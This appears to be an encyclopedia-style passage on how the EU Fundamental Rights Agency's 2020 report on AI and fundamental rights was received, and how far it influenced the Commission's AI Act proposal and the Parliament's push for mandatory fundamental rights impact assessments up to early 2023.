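# Reception and influence of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' 2020 report on artificial intelligence

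## The report of December 2020 and the first reactions to it

The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) is the EU's research and advisory body on human rights. On 14 December 2020 it published *Getting the Future Right*, a study of how companies and public authorities in the EU used artificial intelligence (AI) and how far they considered people's rights when using it. The report is based on about a hundred interviews and contains six recommendations. One is that EU lawmakers consider a general duty to assess AI systems for their effects on fundamental rights before anyone uses them.

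In April 2021, four months after the report, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI. The version adopted in 2024 requires some users of some AI systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, as the report had recommended. The timing alone is weak evidence that the report influenced the law, because lawmakers can cite a report without following it, or adopt its recommendations because someone else had already persuaded them. Separate evidence is needed to show that they cited the report, agreed with it or acted because of it.

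### FRA and EU policy on AI in 2020

FRA, which is based in Vienna, can publish research findings and address opinions to the EU institutions and the member states, but it cannot make binding rules, decide individual complaints or impose fines. Kolman (2025), speaking for the agency's data and digital sector in *Protection of fundamental rights in the EU legal framework for artificial intelligence*, called it the world's biggest collector of human rights data. FRA assesses issues against the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the EU institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. The Charter protects privacy and personal data, but also human dignity, non-discrimination, social security, good administration and the right to a fair trial, and much of what FRA wrote about AI depends on that breadth.

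The European Commission had already published a White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020, setting out options before it drafted a law. It preferred to place binding requirements, in principle, only on high-risk applications. An application would count as high-risk if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was also risky. Recruitment and remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition, would count as high-risk in any sector.

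A public consultation ran until June. At the start of October the EU's heads of state and government asked the Commission for a clear and objective definition of high-risk AI, and on 20 October the European Parliament adopted three resolutions on AI. The next day the German presidency of the Council issued conclusions on AI and the Charter that 26 member states supported or did not oppose. Wahl (2020), in *German Council Presidency Conclusion on Fundamental Rights and AI*, highlighted their insistence on human oversight and transparency. FRA expected the Commission's proposal in the first quarter of 2021. By December most people in Brussels expected a law that would cover fundamental rights, but it was still unclear which duties it would impose and on whom.

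### What the interviews found

The fieldwork consisted of 91 semi-structured interviews with officials and company staff who worked with AI, and ten with experts from supervisory authorities, non-governmental organisations and legal practice. FRA designed the method and wrote the questions, and the consultancy Ecorys carried out the interviews in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain. FRA chose these countries because they differed in their uptake of AI and in how far their policies had developed. The fieldwork focused mainly on social benefits, predictive policing (forecasting where crime will happen or who will be involved), health services and targeted advertising.

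FRA reports ten expert interviews, but Ecorys' *The Safeguarding of Fundamental Rights during the increasing use of AI*, dated December 2021, gives 20 without explaining the difference. Both sources give 91 interviews for the main group, on which most of the findings are based.

FRA defined AI loosely for its interviewees, and the systems they described ranged from a set of if-then rules that granted unemployment benefit with no human review to deep learning for medical images. Only about two thirds of the systems were in use. All but two of the companies used AI in their own operations rather than selling it to other companies. In the terms of the later AI Act, FRA had mostly studied deployers, who use a system, rather than providers, who develop it or put it on the market.

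Practically all interviewees knew about data protection and had heard that AI can discriminate, but their awareness of discrimination was more limited. They rarely raised the subject themselves, few thought their own system could discriminate, and many believed that leaving sex, age or ethnic origin out of the data was enough to prevent it.

One case in FRA's report shows that part of an identification number can stand in for a person's origin, even if the dataset has no field for origin. A tax authority examined its algorithms and found more errors in declarations from people with recently issued identification numbers, nearly all of whom were immigrants. They made these errors because they had never filed a tax return before and did not know how.

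Interviewees were less aware of rights other than these two. Some officials mentioned human dignity or the presumption of innocence, but company staff seldom did, and nobody directly mentioned the rights of children. An employee of a Spanish company said of a system that met data protection rules, "I do not see how human rights are of relevance here". A firm that sold credit scores used gender, age and citizenship in its models but did not see discrimination as its own problem because the lenders made the decisions.

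Virtually all the organisations tested a system before using it, usually for accuracy, technical performance or compliance with data protection law. An Estonian company "looked at whether the system is profitable". Hardly any described an assessment of other rights, and none gave details of a formal, in-depth test for discrimination.

Interviews with ninety-one people can show that such a gap exists and how people inside organisations explain it to themselves, but the interviewees are too few, and spread over too many countries and sectors, to show how common it is. The material on targeted advertising comes from six companies. FRA mostly writes "most" and "many" where a survey would give percentages. The prominent percentages in the report come from other sources. The figure of 42% of EU companies using AI, for instance, is from a Commission survey.

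FRA acknowledges some of the report's limits. The report did not aim to map the use of AI in the five countries or to explain in technical depth how the systems worked. FRA promised interviewees anonymity, which helped them speak freely, so it left out the names of organisations and often the country. As a result, outsiders cannot check the cases.

The finding on assessments is also uncertain because legal and technical staff sometimes worked apart, and some interviewees did not know whether a colleague had looked at fundamental rights. Some assessments may have taken place without their knowledge, so the study may overstate how often assessments were missing. It may equally understate this, because organisations willing to discuss their AI with a rights agency are probably more careful than the rest. A December 2025 FRA report lent the finding some support. It drew on interviews with providers,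 deployers and experts, and again found that many did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically.

### The six opinions

FRA calls its recommendations "opinions" and addresses each to particular institutions.

| FRA opinion | Addressed to | What FRA asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU legislator, member states | Respect for the full range of Charter rights in AI laws and policies, with specific legal safeguards and regular review of how the law defines AI |
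| 2 | EU legislator; member states for support measures | Mandatory impact assessments covering all fundamental rights |
| 3 | EU, member states | Effective accountability, with more money, powers and expertise for existing bodies such as data protection authorities and equality bodies |
| 4 | Member states, Commission | Encouragement to check AI for discriminatory outcomes; funding for research; guidance and tools |
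| 5 | EU and national data protection bodies | Guidance on personal data in AI, and on the terms "automated decision making" and "human review" |
| 6 | EU legislator, member states | Effective access to justice, possibly through a legal duty to tell people who seek redress how a system reaches its decisions |

Opinion 2 matters most for the later history. FRA wanted the assessments to cover the private and public sectors and to take place before the use of "any AI-system". It did not name a single responsible party, but it evidently had both makers and users in mind, because it asked for help for those "developing, using or planning to use" AI to meet their assessment obligations. FRA wanted them to repeat the assessments regularly, where appropriate, while a system is running. They should also work transparently and, as far as possible, publish the outcomes and recommendations. FRA also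 wanted companies and authorities to have a duty to collect the information needed for a thorough assessment.

The proposed duty to assess effects on rights would cover every AI system, which goes well beyond the White Paper, where the Commission had wanted requirements mainly for high-risk applications. FRA's interviews supply a reason for the broader scope. Several people saw no need for a rights assessment because they were sure that their system did not affect rights, a belief that only some kind of assessment can test. The obvious objection is the burden of assessing every system, even spam filters. FRA's response was that the depth of the assessment should vary with a system's complexity, degree of automation and potential for harm. Basic screening would come first and might also alert people to rights they had not considered. FRA left the legislator to decide where screening should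 end and a full assessment begin. It proposed funding, guidelines and training to reduce the burden, particularly for the private sector, and the use of existing checklists.

In the report's cautious wording, the legislator "should consider making mandatory" such assessments. FRA's director was blunter at the launch, where he saw "a need for mandatory risk assessment by the AI sector across all the applications" (O'Flaherty, 2020, *Doing AI the European way*). Anyone judging whether lawmakers followed FRA has to choose between these two versions.

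### How a fundamental rights impact assessment differs from a data protection one

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already required organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. A DPIA describes the processing and its purpose, judges whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to individuals and sets out measures against them. An organisation that cannot mitigate the risks must consult the supervisory authority.

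The phrase "rights and freedoms" is broad, and FRA accepted that a DPIA could in principle cover more than privacy, but it saw two obstacles. The duty to carry out a DPIA arises only where someone processes personal data, so it may not apply to a system that is harmful in other ways. In addition, the people who carry out and supervise DPIAs are experts in data protection, which limits how far they can extend the assessment to other rights. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) starts from the use of the system and covers every right that the use might affect, whether or not personal data are involved.

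A crime-mapping system from the study illustrates the difference. An intelligence agency and a public prosecutor's office used machine learning on crime reports, witness statements, suspects' declarations, and social and demographic statistics. For burglary, the system combined past break-ins with the home addresses of known criminals and the distance from those homes to the burgled houses. It produced a "heat map" of small squares, shaded by the risk of a burglary over the following six months, which the authorities used to decide where to send officers.

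A DPIA for this system covers the personal data that go into it, such as the legal basis for using a witness statement or the security of the records. But the system produces a map of places, which affects whoever lives there. Anyone following FRA's list of points for a FRIA would also have to consider the presumption of innocence, how often the forecasts are wrong in each direction, whether the errors affect some groups more than others, and how residents could learn of the system and complain about it. One interviewee on the project saw a strong risk of bias against particular groups, because police data are never fully neutral or complete. Another view from the same case was that the DPIA had not been thorough enough to safeguard the quality of the model.

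The interviews offer evidence both for and against opinion 2. Most interviewees reported a DPIA, which was legally required, but almost none reported a broader assessment, which was optional. That suggests a legal duty changes what organisations do. Yet some police DPIAs covered the underlying IT architecture but not the AI tool itself, and a financial firm had left its machine learning out of the assessment because it believed that only the data counted. A mandatory FRIA could have similar omissions. FRA's interviews document the gap it wanted to fill, but they did not test whether a mandatory FRIA would fill it.

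### An idea with a history

The idea of a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) predates FRA's report, and Chapter 5.1 largely surveys earlier calls for such assessments and tools for carrying them out. In 2011 the United Nations had endorsed guiding principles under which businesses should examine their effects on human rights. Canada already required its federal administration to assess automated decision systems, using a questionnaire of more than 50 questions that produces a published score. In 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had recommended carrying out a FRIA before developing systems that could harm fundamental rights. FRA had a representative among the group's 52 members, so it had some part in the idea before the interviews for its report.

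The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg separate from the EU, set the closest official precedent. On 8 April 2020 its Committee of Ministers recommended that states assess algorithmic systems before buying them, during development, at regular milestones and throughout their use. The committee had agreed to recommend repeated assessment, one of the more demanding parts of opinion 2, eight months before FRA published its report.

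Two digital rights organisations, Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), had gone further, objecting that the White Paper's risk-based approach failed to safeguard fundamental rights. They proposed that whoever develops or deploys any AI system should have to prove, through "a mandatory human rights impact assessment", that it does not violate human rights (quoted by Rotenberg in *CAIDP Update*). FRA cites Access Now's submission on the White Paper among the calls that preceded its own.

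Around the same time, on 20 October 2020, Parliament passed a resolution on the ethics of AI by a large majority, urging the Commission to create legal obligations for AI, robotics and related technologies. Rotenberg reports that Access Now and EDRi nevertheless found it "cautious and restrained on fundamental rights". The Commission's officials therefore had several sources for the idea of a rights assessment when they wrote their proposal. FRA could add evidence from inside companies and public authorities that hardly anyone was doing such an assessment without a duty to do so.

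### The launch and the press

FRA presented the report on the day of publication at an online conference held with the German Presidency. The announcement listed Didier Reynders, the EU's justice commissioner, as keynote speaker and Christine Lambrecht, the German justice minister, as opening speaker. The German civil liberties group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst reprinted the announcement in *Grundrechte vor "künstlicher Intelligenz" schützen* (2020).

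The panel brought FRA's findings to the institutions that would write and amend the law. *Doing AI the European way*, a notice by Geese, a panellist and member of the European Parliament, lists Kilian Gross, a head of unit in the Commission's digital department, and speakers from the European consumer organisation BEUC and the Council of Europe. Philip Alston, also on the panel, had warned in 2019 as UN special rapporteur of a "digital welfare dystopia", a phrase that FRA quotes in the report.

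DataEthics' *European AI is Human Made, Fed and Driven*, an account of the day, records that many speakers proposed new legal obligations on top of the GDPR, including mandatory FRIAs and stronger oversight bodies. It also points readers to a toolkit for human rights impact assessments of digital products, which the Danish Institute for Human Rights had published a month earlier. The speakers' support shows that Opinion 2 was welcome in these circles, but not that FRA had changed anyone's mind.

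The French news agency AFP began its story with a warning against the "blind adoption" of AI, which it attributed to "one expert". The expert was David Reichel, who had worked on the report, though AFP's wording reads as if he were an outsider. He told AFP that people risked "blindly adopting new technologies" without first assessing their impact. DW's *EU's rights agency warns on AI* (2020) carried the same remark and identified him as one of the experts behind the report.

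The phrase is also stronger than the findings. The report describes companies and public authorities as enthusiastic but cautious, with long test phases and two applications halted after trials. This suggests that they were blind to rights other than data protection, not to risk in general.

Neither news story included a critic of the study or a company's reply. Both reported FRA's main demands for transparency, accountability and safeguards in any future law, but omitted the detail of opinion 2. *FRA: Getting the Future Right*, a section-by-section summary on the specialist website AI-Regulation.com, did cover the chapter on impact assessments, without judging the method or the recommendations.

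## How the Commission used the report in its proposal of April 2021

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, it also published a staff document, the *Impact Assessment* (2021), which set out its evidence and compared the alternatives. This is the best place to look for traces of FRA's report, because the staff gave their sources in footnotes. The document assesses a planned law, so it is not a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), despite the similar name.

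In the chapters on the problem and the policy options, Commission staff cite FRA's report in seven footnotes. Six of the footnotes support statements about the risks AI poses to people's rights. In the seventh, the staff credit FRA with recommending a mandatory fundamental rights impact assessment, an idea they reject in the same paragraph.

### A draft older than the report

On 18 November 2020, almost four weeks before FRA launched its report, Commission staff sent the first version of their impact assessment to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such assessments. Unless the staff had seen FRA's text in advance, they must have added the citations of the report later.

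The Board met on 16 December, two days after the launch, and rejected the draft. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the staff had concentrated on the legal form of the options and said too little about their content. The Board wanted a fuller set of options, including those the staff had considered and discarded, and alternatives for the prohibited practices, the high-risk systems and the obligations. It approved a revised version, submitted on 23 February 2021, but still had doubts about the cost estimates. Neither of its opinions mentions FRA or FRIAs.

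The staff discuss the FRIA in a list of rejected alternatives for obligations and enforcement, which is the kind of material the Board had asked for. They may have added FRA's recommendation to complete the record after the main design was settled. This is an inference, and the November draft could already have dealt with FRIAs, since the Council of Europe had recommended repeated assessments in April 2020.

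The main requirements for high-risk systems, which cover data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security, originated before the agency's report. The European Commission traces all five to the White Paper and the guidelines of its High-Level Expert Group, and calls them the result of two years of preparatory work.

### What the staff cited the report for

The six citations on risks all fall within six pages on violations of fundamental rights. In the first, note 111, the staff cite FRA's report and a 2018 Harvard study for the statement that AI may infringe people's rights when it replaces or supports human decisions or is used for surveillance. FRA's report adequately supports this modest claim. Cases such as the tax authority's show how a violation could happen, though FRA's interviews did not establish that anyone's rights had been violated.

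In note 114, the staff refer readers to further studies of how AI affects all fundamental rights, including work "commissioned by" FRA and the Council of Europe, and link to FRA's report without giving its title. In the same passage they write that AI can affect virtually every right in the Charter. FRA took the same view in its first opinion, but it could not have learned this from its interviewees, who seldom mentioned any right beyond data protection and non-discrimination. The staff were therefore relying more on FRA's knowledge of the Charter than on its fieldwork.

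The closest match concerns the right to an effective remedy. In notes 140 and 141, the European Commission cites FRA for the point that people cannot challenge a decision if they have no information about the system behind it. FRA's sixth opinion deals with the same problem. The Commission also cites an article on predictive policing, a Council of Europe study and a 2017 Italian judgment, which held that describing an algorithm's steps without providing the actual sequence of instructions did not effectively protect the person concerned.

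FRA's report fits the claim least well in note 142, which concerns automated decisions in court proceedings and the right to a fair trial. FRA's fieldwork did not cover courts. A public prosecutor's office took part in the crime-mapping project, but the map helped to direct police officers, not to decide cases. The report can therefore support the claim only through its legal analysis. The staff's other source, a Council of Europe body's 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, fits better.

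In note 146, the staff cite only FRA for the claim that public authorities may be unable to give proper reasons for their decisions, as the right to good administration requires. FRA's interviewees included officials, so the report has more direct evidence on this point. But one of its clearest examples of automation in public administration, a system that granted unemployment benefit without human review, followed if-then rules, which an authority can explain more easily than the output of a machine-learning model.

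None of these notes gives a page number, although the staff give one for an older FRA paper. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the staff had a particular finding in mind or were citing the report as a general authority.

### Where the report is missing

The staff also cited other FRA publications, so not every reference to the agency is to the 2020 report. They cited FRA's list of AI initiatives from 2016 to 2020 for an overview of policy initiatives and ethical codes, and a 2019 paper for facial recognition. On discrimination, they cited a 2018 paper, noting FRA's point that human decisions are also prone to bias and that well-designed AI could reduce it. The 2020 report contained newer material on discrimination from inside companies and public authorities, but the staff did not cite it on that subject.

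Note 93 lists the evidence for the whole account of the problem, including the public consultation, other stakeholder consultations, Parliament's resolution on ethics, the German presidency's conclusions and the work of international organisations. It does not name FRA's report, though the "secondary literature" at the end of the list may include it.

When the European Commission refers to growing evidence that AI affects people's rights, it cites reports by the research organisation AlgorithmWatch with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, and a collection of cases by EDRi. It relies on AlgorithmWatch again for predictive policing and welfare, two of the fields in which FRA had conducted interviews. One likely reason is that FRA had promised anonymity and so could offer only unnamed cases. Commission staff could take named systems from AlgorithmWatch, such as the Dutch ProKid and the German Precobs,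 which outsiders can look up.

A more important omission is FRA's finding that hardly any organisation assessed its AI for effects on rights other than data protection. The staff admit that robust and representative evidence of harm from AI is scarce, because nobody collects the data systematically. FRA's interviews were not representative either, but they were evidence of what organisations did before using a system, which a law on prior assessment would have to change. The staff never use the interviews as evidence of this in the chapters on the problem and the options.

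### Why the Commission rejected a mandatory FRIA

The staff considered requiring a FRIA, or a similar "algorithmic impact assessment", for high-risk AI systems that could affect fundamental rights. They cited examples from Canada and the United States and recommendations from the Council of Europe, FRA and other stakeholders. They rejected the idea in a single sentence, because users of high-risk systems (the "deployers" of the later AI Act) would normally have to carry out a DPIA anyway, and a DPIA already aims to protect a range of rights and "could be interpreted broadly".

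This argument has some merit. The Commission wanted to treat systems for recruitment, credit, public benefits and policing, among others, as high-risk, and nearly all of these process personal data. A second assessment could repeat much of the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and FRA itself had accepted that a DPIA could in principle cover more than privacy.

But the Commission's staff do not answer FRA's objections to relying on data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). They also weaken their own argument forty pages earlier, where they write that violations of fundamental rights can occur even when a system processes only non-personal or anonymised data. In such cases a DPIA may not be required.

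The Commission and FRA differed on what counts as a sufficient safeguard. The Commission considered what the law on DPIAs allows organisations to assess, while FRA had asked organisations what they actually assessed. If safeguards should be judged by what organisations actually assess, the Commission's reason is weak, because organisations could have read the DPIA broadly since the GDPR took effect, and FRA's interviewees had seldom done so.

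### Assessment by providers instead of users

The Commission placed most of the duties on providers. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider would have to set up risk and quality management, test and document the system, and check that it met the legal requirements (a conformity assessment). For most systems that mainly affect fundamental rights, the provider could do this check itself and would then register the system in a public EU database. An outside body would take part if the AI was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside check, such as certain medical devices. The provider would keep monitoring the system after the sale. Users would have lighter duties, mainly human oversight, monitoring and some record-keeping.

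The European Commission gives several reasons for this division. Data protection and equality laws already apply to organisations that use AI, but often not to those that build it. Providers can prevent some problems at the design stage, before a flawed system reaches many users. Users often cannot understand a system without information from the provider. Commission staff considered giving users more extensive risk management duties for systems that threaten fundamental rights, but decided that providers should carry out the assessment.

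Other passages in the same document support the opposite view. The staff write that anyone judging whether an application respects fundamental rights has to consider its purpose and use in context. They also acknowledge that providers may know little about the harm a system causes once it is in use. A provider of the burglary map in FRA's study, for example, could measure how often the forecasts were wrong but could not know how many officers the police would send to a marked square or how they would treat the residents. FRA had mostly studied users, on whom the Commission imposed lighter duties than on providers.

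Opinion 2 was also broader than the proposal, since FRA wanted an assessment before the use of any AI system. Commission staff examined a law with the same requirements for all AI. They assumed that an average system cost €170,000 to develop and that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000, or roughly 4–5%. Based on a high estimate of €65 billion for AI investment in the EU in 2025, compliance would cost at most about €3 billion. If only 5–15% of applications counted as high-risk, the total would be €100 million to €500 million. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) favours mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, on the ground that this was proportionate and kept costs to a minimum.

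The staff calculated these figures by applying the full set of requirements to every system, without the initial screening that FRA had proposed, so the figures do not estimate what FRA's proposal would have cost. The staff also considered an option closer to FRA's idea, in which each provider would judge by general criteria whether its system was high-risk. They conceded that this might cover dangerous uses missing from the Commission's list, but rejected it because companies would face more legal uncertainty and higher costs.

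In the consultation on the White Paper, 42.5% of respondents supported limiting new requirements to high-risk applications and 30.6% had doubts. Most civil society organisations opposed this limit, and several asked for fundamental rights or human rights impact assessments.

The Commission kept fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) in only one part of its proposal, suggesting that voluntary codes of conduct might include them. These codes were meant for systems outside the high-risk category, so the Commission would have encouraged FRIAs for lower-risk systems without requiring them for high-risk ones.

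### The six opinions and the proposal

The European Commission's annual report on the Charter, *Protecting Fundamental Rights in the Digital Age* (December 2021), summarizes the proposal. Judging by that summary and the impact assessment, the Commission took up none of FRA's six opinions in full.

| FRA opinion | Taken up? | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Respect for all Charter rights; regular review of the definition of AI | Partly | Protection of fundamental rights as a key objective, bans on some practices and a definition with an adaptable list of techniques, but strict requirements only for high-risk systems |
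| 2. Mandatory impact assessments covering all rights | No | Conformity assessment by providers; FRIAs only as a possible part of voluntary codes |
| 3. Accountability, with stronger existing oversight bodies | Partly | Access for data protection authorities and equality bodies to documents on high-risk systems within their remit, and cooperation in testing; resources mainly for the authorities that would enforce the AI Act |
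| 4. Checks for discrimination, research funding and guidance | Partly | Binding rules on data quality and testing for high-risk systems |
| 5. Guidance on data protection terms | No | Human oversight of high-risk systems, but no clarification of "automated decision making" or "human review" in data protection law |
| 6. Effective access to justice | Partly | Documentation and traceability to help authorities investigate; no general duty to explain a decision to the person affected |

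Two of these entries need qualification. On discrimination, the Commission went further than FRA by proposing binding rules, whereas FRA had asked member states to encourage checks. However, the Commission's rules covered fewer systems. FRA had addressed opinion 5 to data protection bodies and not to the legislator, so the "no" there does not mean that the Commission refused it.

The partial matches between the report and the proposal are weak evidence of influence. Parliament and the High-Level Expert Group had already asked for transparency, human oversight and protection against discrimination, and the Commission staff credit those two bodies for these requests. The staff refer to the Council of Europe for the public database of high-risk systems. In the chapters on the problem and the options, the only recommendation the staff attribute to FRA's report is the mandatory fundamental rights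 impact assessment.

Parliament had wanted the requirements for high-risk AI to include a right to seek redress. European Commission staff replied in note 206 that this would be covered by separate liability rules, planned for the end of 2021, or by existing law, such as the GDPR right to challenge a fully automated decision. They also decided against a new duty to inform people subject to solely automated decisions, because data protection law already contained one.

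The same reasoning applies to FRA's opinion 6, but it leaves gaps. Liability rules help people who know that they have suffered damage and can trace it to someone. The staff write that a victim of discrimination most likely does not know that an AI system was involved or how it works. The GDPR right they mention covers fully automated decisions, while many of the systems in FRA's study only supported a human decision. The Commission cited FRA's report on the difficulty of obtaining a remedy but left most of the solution to other laws.

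### The Charter report of December 2021

The Commission had another opportunity to use FRA's findings in its annual report on the Charter, published on 10 December 2021, almost exactly a year after FRA's study. That year's edition covered fundamental rights in the digital age. The Commission names three groups of sources: contributions from member states, a consultation of civil society organisations, and reports from EU agencies. Among the agency reports, it singles out FRA's annual reports on fundamental rights, which have a section on digitalisation.

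The Commission cites FRA several times in the opening pages, for instance on the effects of the pandemic on civil society organisations and on human rights in cities, but it cites no FRA publication in the section on AI. The examples in that section are three rulings that the staff had already cited in April. One is the Italian judgment on access to an algorithm. In the others, a Finnish tribunal found a credit-scoring practice discriminatory, and a Dutch court struck down the legal basis of SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud.

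The section lists many rights that AI can affect, including human dignity, good administration, asylum and education. That resembles FRA's approach, and some of it may have come through FRA's annual reports. But the Commission had made the same general point in April, so the resemblance does not show that it went back to the 2020 study.

The Commission kept to its position on the duties of users. It said developers would have to give users enough information to use a system suitably and to meet their obligations under fundamental rights law. FRA's interviews suggest that information about the system would not be enough on its own. The employee in Spain who did not see how human rights were relevant to a system that met data protection rules did not complain of poor documentation. The Commission's summary of its proposal includes no duty that would have required this employee's company to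 look beyond data protection.

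## Parliament, civil society and the demand for impact assessments, 2021 to 2023

The European Parliament and the Council both had to agree to the Commission's proposal, and both could amend it. In June 2023 Parliament voted to require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which the Commission had rejected, before most high-risk uses of AI. FRA's report had little visible influence on this. Parliament called for FRIAs in a resolution that did not mention the report, though it listed the report as background to another resolution, which did not call for them.

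### Parliament's calendar

Parliament adopted its three main resolutions on AI on 20 October 2020, eight weeks before FRA published its report. In April 2021, Commission staff credited Parliament with ideas for the AI Act, referring to positions it had taken before the report was available.

In the four months between FRA's report and the Commission's proposal, Parliament adopted resolutions on AI and international law (20 January 2021) and on the EU's data strategy (25 March). Unlike the October 2020 resolutions on ethics and civil liability, neither was a formal request for AI legislation. The special committee on AI in a digital age (AIDA) produced working papers on health, climate policy and external policy in February and March. Parliament's next resolutions on AI, about education and consumers, came in May, after the proposal was published. Parliament therefore had few formal occasions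 to pass FRA's findings on to the Commission before April 2021.

Individual members could still know the report. Geese, a panellist at its launch, sat on AIDA.

### AIDA lists the report

AIDA had to draw up a long-term plan for AI in the EU. Its rapporteur, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, presented a first text on 2 November 2021. The European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021) already lists FRA's report by title and date among the documents that Parliament says it took into account.

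It takes little for a document to be included in such a list. The one in the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022) had more than 90 entries by the time the committee finished the report, including a resolution on road safety and a Commission paper on ageing. The committee approved the text on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Geese voted in favour, as did Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act. Parliament adopted the resolution on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

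None of the 304 paragraphs that the committee sent to the plenary refers to the report's findings or asks for a FRIA, though two come close. In paragraph 138, on bias, the committee wanted the EU to "consider mandatory human rights due diligence rules at an early stage of development". The wording is as cautious as FRA's own but concerns development, whereas FRA had mostly studied organisations that use AI. In paragraph 141, the committee said compulsory risk self-assessments, together with DPIAs and outside conformity assessments, "could be useful" to make AI on the market safe and trustworthy. The self-assessments might cover fundamental rights, but the paragraph does not mention those rights.

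The committee disagreed with FRA on the scope of regulation. One of the FRA report's main recommendations was at least a basic screening of every AI system. Voss cited the report in his draft but wrote that the vast majority of AI systems in use were almost or completely free of risk, and that only the very few risky uses needed regulation. The committee softened the first claim to say that a majority of systems were "low-risk", but kept the conclusion.

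In paragraph 274, the committee did welcome another FRA project, a set of accountability principles for the use of AI by police and justice authorities, which FRA was developing with the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust. It also asked the Commission to fund the work. AIDA evidently knew the agency and valued its expertise, so it is more significant that the committee took nothing identifiable from the 2020 report.

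### A compulsory FRIA for police and courts

Parliament had by then already demanded FRIAs in one field, policing and criminal justice. On 6 October 2021 it adopted the resolution *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, a much narrower margin than AIDA's. Paragraph 20 called for a compulsory FRIA before the police or the courts deploy any AI system. The assessment should involve civil society, define the safeguards against each risk and, as far as possible, be made public before deployment.

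Apart from the limited field, this is close to FRA's opinion 2. Parliament wanted an assessment of all fundamental rights, carried out openly and before use, for every system in the field, not only those on a list. It also asked for periodic audits by an independent authority once a system was running, which would serve much the same purpose as the repeated assessments FRA had proposed. Parliament thought most AI in policing and justice already required a DPIA and saw the FRIA as an addition to it, whereas the Commission had treated the DPIA as sufficient.

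Yet the 2020 report appears in neither the list of documents nor the text. The European Parliament cites other sources, including the guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group, a February 2020 hearing of its civil liberties committee and the committee's visit to the United States that month. The evidence on predictive policing came from that visit, when the police departments of New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, told members that they had given up their programmes because these were ineffective and discriminatory. Members did not use FRA's interviews on predictive policing in EU countries.

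The committee had begun its work ten months before FRA published its report, which may explain why it relied on older sources. It may also have known of the report and not cited it, but nothing in the resolution suggests this. Members still treated FRA as an adviser on how to carry out a policy they had already chosen, asking it to draft guidelines on AI for police and courts together with the EU's data protection bodies.

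### Civil society turns to the users of AI

Outside Parliament, EDRi, by then a network of 45 organisations, led much of the campaign. On 3 August 2021 it responded to the proposal in *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), objecting that the Commission had applied a product safety framework to a technology whose effects depend on where and how people use it. EDRi wanted users to conduct and publish a human rights impact assessment before putting a high-risk system into use, and to consult organisations representing the people affected.

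EDRi presented the submission as a continuation of its own 2020 recommendations, which predate FRA's report. It had narrowed its demand from all AI systems to high-risk ones, in line with the structure of the Commission's proposed law. The narrower demand was easier for Parliament to adopt as an amendment, but the campaigners gave up the broad scope they had shared with FRA.

In proposed amendments on the duties of users, EDRi (2022) argued that a provider cannot fully assess a system's effects during the conformity check, because they depend on the context of its use. To show that governments would accept such duties, EDRi pointed to the Netherlands, where the interior ministry had developed an assessment of human rights and algorithms for public authorities. It also quoted the Dutch digitalisation minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, who had raised the matter in Brussels in March 2022. This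 precedent was more useful to legislators than FRA's interviews, which had documented a gap, because the Dutch ministry had a working method and a minister willing to defend it.

In November 2021, 123 organisations signed a joint statement on the AI Act. Many of them also responded jointly when Benifei and Tudorache published their draft amendments in April 2022. In that response, published by AlgorithmWatch, they welcomed new duties for users on data quality and human oversight as steps towards a better balance between users' and providers' duties, and called for further obligations.

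### FRA's report on bias

FRA returned to the subject in December 2022 with *Bias in Algorithms*, for which it tested algorithms instead of interviewing the people who used them. It first simulated predictive policing. If a system sends officers to places with many recorded crimes, they record more crimes there, which leads the system to send still more officers. FRA also built models to detect offensive speech and found that some rated harmless sentences as offensive because they contained words such as "Muslim" or "Jew".

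The study filled a gap in the 2020 report, in which FRA had described what organisations believed about discrimination in their systems but could not check whether they were right. FRA now asked for systems to be tested for bias before and during use. The feedback loop also supports repeated assessment, because a system that looks acceptable at first can become more biased in operation. However, the study is only indirect evidence for requiring users to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A provider could test a speech model for bias before selling it, which fits the Commission's division of duties just as well.

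The bias report was published while Parliament was negotiating its amendments, a month before a compromise text on fundamental rights impact assessments came up for discussion. Members had been calling for such an assessment well before the report was published, so it can at most have strengthened their case.

### How Article 29a came about

The demand for impact assessments entered Parliament's work on the AI Act mainly through Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and joint lead negotiator with Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as high risk* reported that when the two presented their joint draft in spring 2022, Benifei said he would ask for an impact study to take better account of vulnerable people and groups. This suggests that the draft did not yet provide for one. It would also have given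 FRA a place on the planned European AI board.

Benifei's group, the Social Democrats, wanted a fundamental rights impact assessment before high-risk systems were used, and several other groups agreed. Benifei called it "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. On 11 January 2023 the two negotiators discussed a compromise text. Agence Europe's *High risk AI systems, co-rapporteurs discuss inclusion of a fundamental rights impact* lists elements including geographical scope, specific risks for certain groups, effects on the environment and compliance with existing law.

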